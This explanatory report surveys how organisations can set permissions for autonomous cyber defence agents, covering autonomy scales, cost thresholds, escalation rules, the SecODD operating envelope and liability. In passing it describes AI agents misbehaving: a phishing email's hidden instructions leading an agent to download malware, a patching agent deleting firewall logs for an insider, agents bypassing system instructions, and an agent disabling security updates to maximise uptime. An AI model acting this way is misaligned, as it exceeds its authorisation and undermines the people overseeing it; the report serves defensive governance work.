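# Permissions specifications for autonomous cyber defence agents

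## Autonomous cyber defence agents and the permissions they need

An autonomous cyber defence agent is software that detects and responds to attacks on a computer network and chooses at least some of its actions without a person approving them first. It might disconnect a laptop that shows signs of malware, block traffic to a suspicious address or lock a user's account. These actions can stop an attack but can also keep people from working, so an organisation that runs such an agent has to decide what it may do, to which machines, under what conditions and with whose approval. A permissions specification is the document that records those decisions, preferably in a form that other software can check, though there is no standard form yet.

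### From alert to recovery

Many organisations run a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that monitor their systems and respond to attacks. Work there usually begins with an alert from a monitoring tool, such as a warning about a login from an unusual country or a program that is renaming thousands of files. An analyst decides whether the alert deserves attention, then investigates by pulling logs and checking what else the same user or machine has done. If the attack looks real, the team moves to containment, which limits the attack by, for example, isolating a computer, blocking traffic or disabling an account. During recovery, the team removes the intruder's software, restores data from backups and puts machines back into service. For familiar kinds of incident, the team follows a playbook, a prepared sequence of steps.

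An agent can take over at any of these stages, but the risks differ a lot. For detection, *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that retrieves logs and correlates events across systems when a first detection looks serious. This mostly involves reading data, whereas containment and recovery change live systems. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, an overview that grew out of a NATO research project, wanted an agent that would be "a doer, not merely a watcher". Kott considered gathering more information benign, but warned that quarantining data, stopping processes or cutting connections can do damage. Kott acknowledged that ordinary security tools already take some action, such as dropping suspicious packets and quarantining suspected malware, but they do little to plan a response of several steps and weigh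 the options.

Lazer and colleagues also describe a proposal by Oesch and co-authors to limit each agent to a single stage, or a narrow part of one, because having fewer actions simplifies training and the division matches how SOCs already split their work. This limit should also shorten the permissions specification.

### Two kinds of agent

The older line of research uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward. Developers build a simulated network, called a gym. At each step the agent observes the network's state, picks an action from a fixed list (scan this machine, restore that one, do nothing) and receives a score. The score might fall for every machine the attacker controls and for every healthy machine the agent has taken offline. Over many simulated attacks, training shifts the agent towards actions that lead to higher total scores. In *Autonomous Cyber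 Defence*, Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use.

The newer kind is built around a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. The model takes in a goal in ordinary language along with alerts and logs, produces a plan, calls software tools to carry out the steps, and revises the plan based on the results. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on such agents in 2026. They note that these systems can pursue goals that nobody has fully specified, such as minimising a server's downtime, which leaves the method almost entirely open.

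These designs go wrong in different ways. A reinforcement-learning agent with a fixed list can take only the actions on it, because each of its outputs corresponds to a listed action. However, it may pick one at the wrong moment, particularly on a real network that differs from the simulated one. A language-model agent with access to a command line can put together actions that nobody listed. It also processes text that attackers can write. The six agencies describe a phishing email whose hidden instructions lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware, an example of prompt injection. The same prompt can also produce different actions on different occasions, so one clean test run is weak evidence of how the agent will behave later.

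Lazer and colleagues set out a five-step scale of autonomy. At level 0, a system gives a fixed answer to a single request. By level 4, it plans, acts and learns continuously, and auditors struggle to follow it. The scale is useful for describing products but less useful for writing permissions, because it grades the whole agent, and an organisation may reasonably give one agent full autonomy over log searches and no autonomy over the payroll server.

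### The cost of waiting and the cost of acting

Suppose a company's order-processing server starts sending large files at two in the morning to an address it has never contacted. An agent could isolate the server within seconds. If it has to ask first, the analyst on call needs twenty minutes to wake up, log in and read the evidence, and a thief could finish copying the customer database in that time. But the traffic may come from a new backup job that someone forgot to announce. The alert is then a false positive, an alarm about legitimate activity, and isolating the server needlessly halts orders until morning.

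Kott described this as a balance between the risk of harming a friendly computer and the losses from failing to act. In a simplified version, let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *L* the extra damage an attacker does while the agent waits for the analyst, and *D* the cost of isolating a healthy server. If the analyst always decides correctly once awake, acting at once has the lower expected cost when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*D*, which is the same as *p* > *D*/(*D* + *L*). With *L* at £200,000 and *D* at £50,000, the agent should act alone whenever the probability of a real attack exceeds 20 per cent. If the server handles every order the company takes and *D* is £800,000, the threshold for the same action rises to 80 per cent, even though the evidence of an attack is unchanged.

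Such probabilities are hard to reach because attacks are rare among the events a SOC monitors. If 100 of 100,000 events are malicious, a detector that catches 99 per cent of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will raise 99 correct alerts and 999 false ones. An alert by itself then means about a 9 per cent chance of an attack, below even the lower threshold. The thresholds will also be rough, because organisations rarely know *L* or *D* precisely.

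Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September 2026 that attackers can automate more freely than defenders. He pointed out that attackers get a clear signal of success when an exploit works, whereas defenders often get no such signal (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A failed attack may do the attacker no harm, but a failed defensive action affects the live system, as when a patch takes down the company's remote-access network or a new firewall rule breaks a business function. Chismon wrote that some board members would see little difference between an outage caused by an attacker and one caused by the defenders, except that "the board can’t shout at an attacker over the phone". He concluded that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it, and that agentic defence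 is not yet ready to rely on.

Kott had reached nearly the opposite conclusion and called autonomy a necessity. Much of the disagreement comes from the setting. Kott had in mind a vehicle or an industrial robot with no security expert on board, under attack from malware that has already cut or faked the machine's link to the control centre. On an office network with a staffed SOC, an agent can usually ask someone, and the practical difficulties are the response time and the number of other requests waiting.

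### How far AI-assisted attacks change the balance

On 3 November 2026, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that AI was helping to uncover software flaws in record numbers, with the Linux kernel project alone patching more than a thousand in a month, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using agentic offensive frameworks, which were built for authorised security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC found that these frameworks work faster than unaided human attackers, search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run at scale (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven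 attacks*). They can now take minutes to find a forgotten access key that might previously have gone unnoticed for years.

Martin's account of the warning gives no published count of incidents, so the size of the rise is unclear. There are signs of strain among defenders. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reported on 1 December that some firms could not keep up and attributed this to AI, though others in the industry disagreed.

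The number of requests an agent sends matters when setting its permissions, because the same few people have to review them all. If an agent sends sixty requests in a night and each takes ten minutes to judge properly, the analyst on duty needs ten hours. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes a British government trial in which teams from nine public bodies used AI models for a month to search government code for weaknesses. They recorded 407 findings for £13,000 in model usage, and the organisers learned that agents produce candidate findings far faster than people can validate them. That work was not urgent, so the findings could wait in a queue, but containment requests usually can't.

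The November warning is weaker support for autonomous containment than it first appears. The NCSC said that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, that standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least until someone builds a stealthier one. Much of the remedy is finding stray keys and closing unprotected interfaces, which staff can do in working hours with a person checking each change. The case for letting an agent act alone therefore depends on the attacks that these measures don't prevent.

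### Ability, credentials, instructions and authorisation

Once an organisation lets an agent act, four things are easy to confuse: what the agent is able to do, what its credentials allow, what it is instructed to do, and what the organisation has authorised. A scenario from the six agencies shows how they differ. A company sets up an agent to install software patches and gives it write access to the whole file system. A malicious insider then asks it to patch every machine and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the record of who connected to the network.

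| | What determines it | In the patching scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability | The software and the tools connected to it | The agent can write and delete files |
| Credentials | The accounts, keys and access rights it holds | Write access to the whole file system |
| Instructions | The goal or prompt it receives | Install the patch and clean up the logs |
| Authorisation | A decision by the organisation | Install patches |

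The agent was able to delete the logs, and its credentials and instructions allowed it to. Only its authorisation ruled this out, and the system did not record that authorisation in a form that could block the deletion. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, in which someone with few rights gets a trusted program with many rights to act for them. The audit trail records the activity under the trusted program's name, which delays discovery.

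Telling the agent in its prompt to leave logs alone would help somewhat, but the agencies warn that language-model agents may bypass even system-level instructions in pursuit of a goal. An agent can also follow the wording of an instruction in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, an agent told to maximise uptime might switch off security updates to avoid reboots. A firm limit needs an enforcement point, a component outside the agent's own reasoning that allows or blocks each requested action.

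An agent can also be authorised to take actions that it lacks the technical access to carry out. An organisation may authorise its agent to isolate any server but forget to issue credentials for the servers it moved to a new cloud provider, then discover the omission during an attack.

### Least privilege, default deny and reversibility

Least privilege is the rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. The agencies apply it to time as well as scope, recommending credentials that expire when the task is done. Under this rule, the patching agent would have had write access to program folders but not to the logs.

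Default deny forbids whatever is not expressly permitted. For a defence agent, it takes the form of an action catalogue, which lists the only actions the agent may request. The alternative, a list of prohibited actions, fails the first time an agent comes up with a harmful action that is not on the list. The drawback of default deny is that an unfamiliar attack may call for a step that nobody put in the catalogue. The agencies also want agents to stop and call a person when a situation is uncertain. Stopping is safe for an agent that pays invoices, but a defence agent that stops halfway through containing an attack leaves the attacker at work, so its designers have to choose a safe fallback for each action.

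Whether an action needs approval beforehand depends largely on whether it can be reversed. Staff can reconnect an isolated laptop or re-enable a locked account in minutes, and restoring a system to its earlier state in this way is called rollback. Wiping a disk that has no backup is permanent, as is deleting a log. The agencies advise organisations to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, and to require human approval for high-impact actions generally. They add that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. Even a reversible action can cause lasting harm. If an agent disconnects the order-processing server overnight, staff can reconnect it in a moment, but the business still loses the orders that customers placed elsewhere in the meantime.

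The NCSC framework that accompanied Chismon's argument therefore uses reach, impact, criticality and predictability, as well as reversibility, to assess automation. Isolating one office laptop scores well on all five. A firewall change across a whole site is just as easy to undo, but it affects far more systems and its side effects are harder to foresee. The joint guidance gives stricter general advice, which is to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, that rules out autonomous containment on any important server. The NCSC co-wrote that guidance and is also building Cyber Shield, a national defence capability. Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that Cyber Shield's agents would find weaknesses and defend against them without necessarily needing human intervention. Chismon has acknowledged that nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defensive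 actions safe enough to deploy.

### Why access control does not settle the matter

Organisations already use access control to manage permissions. Ordinary access control allows or denies a request based on who is making it, which resource it concerns and what operation they want to perform. If an agent's role includes isolating servers, it can isolate one at two in the morning or on the afternoon of the payroll run, whether the evidence is one weak alert or a confirmed theft, and whether the server is the first or the fortieth it has isolated that night.

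Part of this problem, stale permission decisions, has a known fix. The agencies observe that static checks often miss the context in which an agent acts, and that a system which checks rights only at start-up may keep accepting a permission that is no longer valid. They recommend checking every request as it arrives. More elaborate access-control systems can also take account of the time of day or the sensitivity of the data. But repeating a check against the same rule gives the same result, and somebody still has to write a rule about how much evidence justifies taking a given server offline and how many servers can be down at once.

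Organisations mostly never wrote such rules for human administrators. A system administrator typically holds credentials that could shut down the company's email during the working day, and colleagues rely on that person's judgement, training and wish to keep their job. They have none of these assurances with an agent that holds the same credentials. Attackers can also exploit this gap. If they learn that the agent isolates any server showing a certain pattern of traffic, they can fake the pattern, and the agent would take the server down while passing every access check.

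## What expert interviews and policy studies recommend

Military researchers were among the first to write down limits for autonomous defence agents. In 2016, a NATO research group began work on agents that would protect vehicles, ships and drones from enemy malware. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018) describes the group's design, which reached its revised form in September 2019. A reference architecture lists the parts a system needs and the requirements it should meet. Most of this one concerns how the agent senses, plans and learns, but a few of its requirements function as permissions without being labelled as such.

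The agent proposed by Kott and colleagues must let a human controller observe, direct and change its actions when circumstances permit. They expected that circumstances often wouldn't, because an enemy may jam the radio or the crew may keep silent to avoid detection. The agent may delete or quarantine software, but only on its own computer and only within the rules of engagement, the military's standing orders on the use of force. It may also copy itself to another friendly computer, under "exceptional and well-specified conditions of military necessity". Critics had already rejected proposals for "good viruses", programs that spread by themselves to do something useful. Kott and colleagues replied that their agent would spread only among authorised, cooperating machines.

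These requirements refer to rules of engagement and well-specified conditions but do not spell out either. Someone else has to write them, and the result would look much like a permissions specification.

A scenario in *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (2019) shows how an agent can begin acting without human control within seconds. An agent on a device such as an Android phone sees suspicious activity and tries to reach its control node. Three seconds into the scenario, it has no reply and contacts two neighbouring agents. At twelve seconds, with no reply from them either, it blocks or redirects the suspect traffic on its own. Giving the agent more authority when nobody answers may be sensible on a battlefield, but it lets an attacker who can jam the link choose when the agent acts alone. An office that copied the rule would have to decide whether an analyst's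 failure to respond overnight counts as consent.

The NATO group weighed harm from acting against harm from waiting, which it said could include death and destruction. Kott later weighed the same two harms. In *Autonomous Cyber Defense Introduces Risk*, Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2021) made a similar comparison for organisations' networks more generally. They considered autonomous defences essential where people can't respond at the speed or scale required, but warned that these defences could themselves cause functional, safety, security, ethical or moral harm.

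This list makes it harder to apply the threshold from the previous section, *p* > *D*/(*D* + *L*), which measures every harm in pounds. If an agent locks a hospital ward's accounts on a false alarm, the lost working time may cost a few hundred pounds, but a delayed treatment has no agreed price. A hospital would probably want to require approval for that action whatever the estimated cost. Ligo, Kott and Linkov concentrated on training, feedback to the algorithm and constraints on it. Such constraints can improve the agent's choices, but they don't replace an enforcement point.

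### What the interviewees asked for

Lohn and colleagues put the question to a wider group, interviewing 23 people in Britain, the United States and Australia around the turn of 2023. The interviewees came from governments, universities, defence research organisations and companies, and also included international lawyers. The study was a joint project of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It used purposive sampling, which means choosing people for their knowledge rather than at random. All interviewees spoke anonymously. The interviewers followed a common guide but could pursue other points, and then sorted the answers into themes.

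From this work Lohn and colleagues drew six requirements for a trustworthy system.

| Requirement | What it asks for |
| --- | --- |
| Adaptability | The system copes with changes in the threat |
| Auditability | It records the agent's decisions and reasons for later review |
| Directability | Operators can redirect or terminate it |
| Observability | Operators get enough data to follow events and judge its performance |
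| Security | The agent resists leaks, theft and compromise |
| Transferability | It works on real networks that differ from its training environment |

A permissions specification can cover directability, auditability and observability fairly easily by stating who may stop the agent, what it must log and what the analyst on duty must be able to see. It cannot make an agent transferable, so an organisation can only respond to doubts about transferability, for example by keeping permissions narrow until the agent has a record on the organisation's own network. Adaptability is difficult for a different reason, because an agent that keeps learning after approval gradually becomes different from the one that was approved.

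Lohn and colleagues also called for authorisation thresholds, with policy guidance setting initial targets for capability and trustworthiness according to the risk of the decisions an agent may make. They compared this to DEFCON, the US military's alert scale, because the right threshold may change with the threat. They left open whether an emergency should ever give an agent more autonomy and whether some actions should always need human authorisation.

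They left the error limits to later guidance, and strict limits would be hard to verify. Suppose an organisation will let an agent block a single outside address if it errs less than once in 20 times, but wipe a computer only if it errs less than once in 10,000. A tester needs about 60 consecutive trials without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the agent meets the first limit, and about 30,000 for the second. Those trials must also resemble real incidents. Agents should rarely wipe computers, so live use will not produce 30,000 cases, and the organisation has to rely on simulation or keep a person in charge of that action.

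Interviews like these can show which problems informed people worry about, but not how common a view is. The footnotes give some indication, as Lohn and colleagues cite seven interviews for the idea of an autonomy scale, six for the worry that operations will outpace people, and one for tying autonomy levels to testing requirements. But seven out of 23 doesn't measure support for the scale, because the other sixteen may have disagreed or never discussed it. The list of six requirements has no such references. Anonymity probably made officials more candid, but it also stops readers from checking whether an interviewee builds or funds the agents under discussion.

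A bigger weakness is that no such system was in operational use at the time, so the interviewees were predicting how people would supervise these agents, with little chance to try it themselves. The study also concentrated on reinforcement learning, and the interviews began within weeks of ChatGPT's release. If someone repeated the interviews today, I expect prompt injection, for example, would feature more prominently.

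### Levels of autonomy

Lohn and colleagues suggested a scale for defence agents similar to the one carmakers use for vehicles, which runs from simple driver assistance to cars that need no driver. Unlike Lazer and colleagues' scale, which grades an agent as a whole, theirs assigns a level to each action according to its complexity and the impact of an error. Most of the people Lohn and colleagues consulted saw partial autonomy as a necessary step towards full autonomy.

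Two of the four researchers, Knack and Burke, returned to the subject in 2024 in *Autonomous Cyber Defence: Authorised bounds for autonomous agents*. The evidence here on their argument is second-hand. CounterShadow, a company that promotes autonomous security software, says the Turing Institute identified "Task Autonomy" and "Conditional Autonomy" as the best frameworks for most operations, but it doesn't attribute this to a particular report. Scales for surgical robots use the same two terms. A robot with task autonomy carries out a specific job once a person starts it, while one with conditional autonomy proposes a plan for a person to choose or approve. The institute may have meant something similar. CounterShadow's account is not enough to establish Knack and Burke's full set of levels or what they recommend about a permissions specification.

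Product labels also cause confusion in the market. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, argued that the security industry confuses automation with autonomy, and proposed a scale from 0 to 5 to distinguish them. The paper classed XBOW, an AI system that topped a leaderboard for finding software flaws, as only semi-autonomous because it needed human oversight. Systems have improved a lot since June 2025, but a buyer still can't tell from the word "autonomous" whether a product chooses its own response or runs a fixed playbook quickly.

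*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), written from inside a large company, makes a distinction I find more useful for writing permissions. It uses one five-level scale for what an agent is capable of and another for how much autonomy the company allows it. The company considers an agent's capability when setting the allowed level, but capability doesn't determine that level. Agents at the third capability level resemble junior operators and more capable ones resemble senior operators, but a company could still tightly restrict a "senior" agent near its payroll system. Under Lohn and colleagues' thresholds, more trust mostly leads to more autonomy. The two-scale approach lets a company give a capable agent less autonomy, because a mistake by an agent with wide reach can do more damage.

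Even a good autonomy scale leaves out most of the information an enforcement point needs. "Level 3" does not specify which servers an agent may isolate or at what hours. *SecODD* (2026) therefore borrows a different idea from self-driving cars, the operating envelope, which lists the conditions under which a car may drive itself.

### What has changed since 2023

The finding that nobody had such a system in operation is partly out of date. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026), a paper from Canada's Balsillie School of International Affairs, calls automated real-time defence "an operational reality". Most of it runs on fixed rules and playbooks, though some newer systems adapt their response to the context within tight limits. In July 2026, the paper still described agents that independently select their responses as largely conceptual or at an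 early stage.

Whether autonomous defence is "in use" therefore depends on the definition. Lohn and colleagues meant a broad agent that makes many kinds of high-impact decisions across a network. Their finding may well still hold for that kind of agent, but it is less informative about narrow ones. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that 85.7 per cent of the defensive systems it covered could carry out at least some actions autonomously, as could all of the offensive ones. The survey counted systems, so this figure doesn't show how many organisations run them. The defensive systems also mostly did lower-risk work, such as sorting alerts and running predefined fixes.

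Security practitioners' attitudes have also changed. *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks* (2026) reports that five years earlier they were gradually adopting AI for monitoring but strongly hesitated over autonomous action that might disrupt services. The paper argues that trust takes time to build and that time is running out. Its criterion for deployment is that the agent should leave the organisation better off under all circumstances, including when an attacker is trying to abuse it. Testing against ordinary attacks won't establish this, because an attacker who knows about the agent may tailor the attack to it.

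### Four principles for defence at machine speed

Yazdinejad and colleagues describe what they call a governance latency gap. A power grid's defence system may need to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds, but authorising that step takes minutes or longer. Because nobody can approve the action as it happens, they want people to exercise their judgement earlier, when they design and configure the system. They propose four principles.

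One recommendation is to keep autonomous action within an operating envelope, or "autonomy envelope", that an operator documents in advance. In a power grid example, the agent may isolate parts of the network and reroute control traffic. It may not touch protection relays, the devices that disconnect a circuit before a fault damages it, except under emergency authority. The agent must escalate to a person when a situation crosses set thresholds. It must also leave records that let outside reviewers reconstruct each decision, including which versions of the model and policy applied. Operators of connected systems should agree on common terms and channels, and notify each other when an automated action may affect a neighbour.

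The escalation principle comes with a rule. In slightly simplified notation, the agent escalates if

*t* > *T*, or confidence < *c*, or risk > *r*, or externality > *x*.

Here *t* is elapsed time and *T* its limit, confidence is how sure the agent is of its assessment, and externality is the effect on systems that belong to others. The operator sets the cut-offs *c*, *r* and *x*. Any one condition is enough to require escalation, so an agent that is 99 per cent sure of an attack must still escalate if its response would cut off a neighbouring utility.

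Because the conditions are joined by "or", adding more can only increase the number of escalations. If each of the four catches 5 per cent of requests, independently of the others, about 18.5 per cent will need a person. An agent that makes sixty requests in a night would send about eleven to the analyst, or nearly two hours of work at ten minutes each. The true figure would be lower if the conditions tended to occur together. Yazdinejad and colleagues suggest tracking both false and missed escalations, which would show an operator whether the cut-offs need adjusting.

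This rule is in some tension with the argument for it, because escalating to a person takes too long if a substation needs isolating within milliseconds. Yazdinejad and colleagues allow for this by letting the system drop into a "reduced-authority safe mode" instead of requesting authorisation. They leave the operator to decide what the agent may still do in that mode, which then matters more than almost anything else in the envelope. Their grid case is a stylised scenario, useful for finding gaps like this one but not evidence that the principles would work on a real grid.

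They also compared their proposals with existing international frameworks. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process and the OECD's recommendations on AI endorse bounded autonomy only as a general principle. The United Nations norms on state behaviour in cyberspace give more practical guidance on coordination, but they concern states, whereas private companies will operate most defence agents. None of these frameworks sets specific limits, such as how many servers an agent may isolate.

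### Should a person be able to interrupt?

These studies disagree most sharply about what people should do once an agent has started to act. Lohn and colleagues want operators to be able to redirect or terminate it. Kott thought intervening mid-operation was unlikely to help, and compared it to a passenger in a self-driving car grabbing the wheel when a pedestrian steps out. The passenger has driven less since buying the car, is probably not paying attention, and may spoil a manoeuvre that would have worked. Kott thought intervention was even less likely to help in cyber defence, because people are fairly good at driving, but network events are too fast and too numerous for them.

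The analogy fits actions that are over in seconds, but many containment actions last longer. An isolated server stays isolated for hours, so an analyst who learns after ten minutes that the suspicious traffic came from a backup job can still reconnect it. Lohn and colleagues point out that large file transfers take time and that automated attackers may move slowly to avoid detection. In some cases, defenders could deliberately slow their own network or switch to manual operation so that people can keep up.

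Kott still wanted people involved. Developers would set the agent's goals and test it beforehand, and supervisors could change its goals, criteria and constraints while it ran, as long as they did so deliberately and did not seize control in the middle of an action. Kott also wanted a clear protocol for handing responsibility between the agent and a remote centre. Both sides would therefore have people write the limits in advance. I think a permissions specification should set the rule for each action. For example, it could forbid interruption during a step that takes two seconds but give people the right to reverse any isolation afterwards.

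*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) takes a harder line against full autonomy, partly because attackers can exploit uniformity. If a thousand companies use the same agent, an attacker who learns how to trick it into disconnecting a server can repeat the trick at all of them. Human teams also make mistakes, but they don't all make the same one. The paper also cites the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 American contest between machines that attacked and defended without human help. The winner then finished last in a tournament against human teams. This result is weak evidence about current agents because, as Lohn and colleagues note, the competitors used almost no machine learning and relied on techniques that people had largely prescribed. The argument from uniformity applies however capable the agent is, and it supports requiring human approval for actions that would be very damaging if an attacker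 triggered them.

### The edge of the network

Lohn and colleagues confined their agents to the defended network and ruled out offensive action beyond it. The law sets a similar limit for companies. Britain's Computer Misuse Act, for example, makes unauthorised access to a computer an offence, even for a victim who breaks into the thief's machine to delete stolen files. ACDA's submission to the Australian government favoured more active defence but reserved "hacking back" for authorised government agencies. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* holds that Australia must itself comply with international law when it uses autonomous cyber capabilities.

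Policy language can blur the line between defence and disruption. Just Security quotes an American strategy's promise to promote agentic AI for "network defense and disruption". A government agency may have legal authority to do both, but a company that buys a tool built for both purposes needs a specification that doesn't permit disruption.

The rule "stay inside the network" is also hard to apply, because a company may rent servers from a cloud provider, hold a login to a supplier's system and let staff read email on their own phones. An agent with those credentials could act on other people's property without breaking into anything. ACDA identified legal ambiguities as an obstacle to active defence, and singled out honeypots and trackers as valuable tools. A honeypot is a decoy that can run entirely on the defender's own machines, but a tracker hidden in a stolen document may send data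 from someone else's machine, so such a tracker should probably stay out of the action catalogue until a lawyer has approved it.

An action inside the network can also have effects outside it. Yazdinejad and colleagues give the example of an agent that isolates a substation and disrupts a neighbouring grid, possibly in another country, whose operators may take the disruption for an attack. Catching this requires a rule about the action's effects, such as their externality threshold, because a rule about where the agent acts would permit it.

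### Who is liable for the damage

An agent might miss an attack it should have stopped, overreact to an imaginary one, or fall for a deception no person would believe. Lohn and colleagues, citing three interviews, warned that it may be unclear in such cases who is at fault and how to assess the damages. They noted that ordinary security products and hired testers already raise similar questions, and saw no need for immediate regulation.

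interface, a European think tank, calls part of the difficulty the problem of "many hands": several companies develop, integrate and run an agent, and each can point to the others. It is also hard to prove that somebody could have prevented the harm when the agent's decisions are unpredictable. As a possible model, interface cites Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which shifts liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy.

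I doubt that this carries over neatly. A carmaker decides how its car drives and the owner can change little, but a defence agent's customer chooses which servers the agent may isolate and how much evidence it needs to do so. *SecODD* accordingly has the deploying organisation authorise the agent and a SOC supervisor oversee it, while spreading responsibility for the system itself across AI vendors, suppliers of playbooks and models, outside security providers and infrastructure companies.

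Suppose an agent shuts down the order-processing server because a supplier's playbook misclassifies a backup job as data theft. If the company had authorised the agent to do this on that level of evidence, the supplier can argue that the company accepted the risk. If the company had forbidden it and the enforcement point let the request through, whoever built or configured the enforcement point would face scrutiny. A dated permissions specification with a named approver, kept alongside the agent's logs, would show which of these happened. A court might still find that the approval was careless, or that the supplier should have warned the company about backup jobs.

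## What a permissions specification contains

The NATO designers referred to well-specified conditions without spelling them out, and Lohn and colleagues left their authorisation thresholds to later guidance. *SecODD*, a framework by the South Korea-based researchers Jina Kang, Jeong-Han Yun and Hyesong Choi, comes closer to a usable document. It covers where an agent may act, when a person must still be able to intervene, and what evidence the organisation must keep. Most of the fields of a permissions specification follow from it, though it is not a finished specification itself.

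### The operating envelope

Regulators of self-driving cars call the operating envelope an operational design domain, hence the "ODD" in the formula below. Kang, Yun and Choi build theirs for defence agents from four lists:

- *A*: classes of asset, such as servers, user accounts and network segments
- *T*: time windows, such as normal operation, maintenance and change freezes
- *D*: levels of data sensitivity
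- *P*: defensive responses, such as observing, isolating and changing policy

One item from each list makes a combination, for example isolating an office laptop that holds internal data during normal operation. The operating envelope is the set of combinations in which the organisation authorises the agent to act:

ODD_sec ⊆ *A* × *T* × *D* × *P*

The right-hand side stands for every possible combination, and the symbol ⊆ means that the envelope is a selection from them. Selecting combinations gives finer control than four separate lists of permitted items. For example, a company may want its agent to isolate laptops but only watch the payroll server. Separate lists would contain both "isolate" and "payroll server", which would let the agent isolate the payroll server too.

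*SecODD* illustrates the envelope with an imaginary company SOC. The agent may isolate machines that no live service depends on, but it needs two approvals to act on customer-facing services. If its information about planned changes is missing or stale, it may only propose actions. It needs explicit authorisation in advance for sessions involving trade secrets or sensitive personal data. It may never revoke every login credential in the company at once.

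### Exceptions in an emergency

Some attacks justify an action that would otherwise be too risky. *SecODD* handles these cases with a rule, Φ(ω, *c*), that decides whether to admit a combination ω in the current context *c*. The context can include the severity of the incident and how recently the systems involved proved that they were in a trustworthy state. A severe ransomware alert plus a recent proof might temporarily let the agent isolate a production server that is normally off limits.

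The formal definition mistakenly applies the rule to combinations already in the envelope, so read literally it could never admit the production server. An organisation can fix this by writing a second list, *X*, of combinations it is willing to allow in an emergency. The agent may then act in any combination that is in the envelope, or that is in *X* and satisfies Φ at that moment, so an emergency, real or faked, cannot permit an action outside both lists.

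Because attackers can fake an emergency, each exception also needs its own cap and end time. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025), a proposed machine-readable format for rules on AI agents, requires every exception to have an approver, a justification and a period of validity. The format checks only that the period is a number followed by a unit, so it would accept "99y", and someone still has to set a maximum period.

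### Control states and the chance to intervene

*SecODD* puts an agent in one of four control states at any moment.

| State | What the agent may do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *s*₀ Advisory | Propose an action for a person to approve | A playbook awaiting an analyst's sign-off |
| *s*₁ Reversible automated | Act alone if staff can undo the action within a set time | Quarantining a computer for a few minutes |
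| *s*₂ High-impact automated | Act under advance authorisation, with a compulsory review afterwards | Freezing the account that a critical program runs under |
| *s*₃ Halt | Almost nothing, as the agent is suspended | An operator has stopped the agent |

Events such as an alarm, an override or a failed integrity check on an update move the agent between states. The state also determines what the organisation must do. An advisory agent needs only ordinary AI governance, while a high-impact one needs formal authorisation, independent validation and proof that someone can pay for the damage.

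In the automated states, the framework asks how likely it is that a person could intervene in time:

*P*_int(*s*, *t*) = the probability that a qualified person can override the agent within the override window, given state *s* and time *t*.

An organisation can estimate this probability from drills. If its SOC runs 40 unannounced drills at night and the analyst stops the agent within ten minutes in 34 of them, the estimate is 85 per cent. With so few drills, the true figure could plausibly be from 71 to 93 per cent. SecODD's default test requires the 95th percentile of response times to fall within the window, which means a probability of at least 95 per cent, so this SOC fails the test at night.

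The organisation could respond by limiting the agent to giving advice at night, but help when nobody is awake is much of the reason for having it. Lengthening the override window to half an hour is reasonable for a laptop, whose owner is probably asleep too, but much less so for a server that takes orders around the clock. Passing the test shows only that the analyst would have time to make a decision, not that the decision would be right.

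### Seven conditions for due care

After an accident, an organisation may have to show that it took reasonable precautions. *SecODD* lists seven conditions, which it calls a Mitigation Safe Harbor:

1. The organisation has a versioned envelope and a list of forbidden actions.
2. Qualified people authorise high-impact actions in advance and can review them within the override window.
3. Independent evaluators have attacked the agent and tested it in shadow mode, where it recommends actions without taking them.
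4. Tamper-evident logs record the agent's inputs, model and policy versions, confidence scores, commands, overrides and updates.
5. The organisation installs safety-critical updates by the vendor's deadline.
6. Staff rehearse rollback, and overrides through more than one channel, on a published schedule.
7. The organisation reports incidents to the relevant authority after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

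Despite the name, meeting these conditions gives no legal immunity. Kang, Yun and Choi present them as a way to organise evidence. They found that South Korea's AI law and official security guidance don't yet call for anything as specific as a declared envelope.

One of their measures, evidence completeness, is the share of required records that investigators can find. The default pass mark is 95 per cent. If an incident requires 20 records, the organisation passes with 19, even if the missing one shows who approved the action. An organisation would do better to name a few records that it must always have and apply the percentage to the rest.

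### A specification for an invented company

The specification below is an illustration, and the company and numbers are invented. Calder Parts is a wholesaler with 900 office laptops, 60 internal servers and 8 critical servers. Its agent's only job is to contain ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key.

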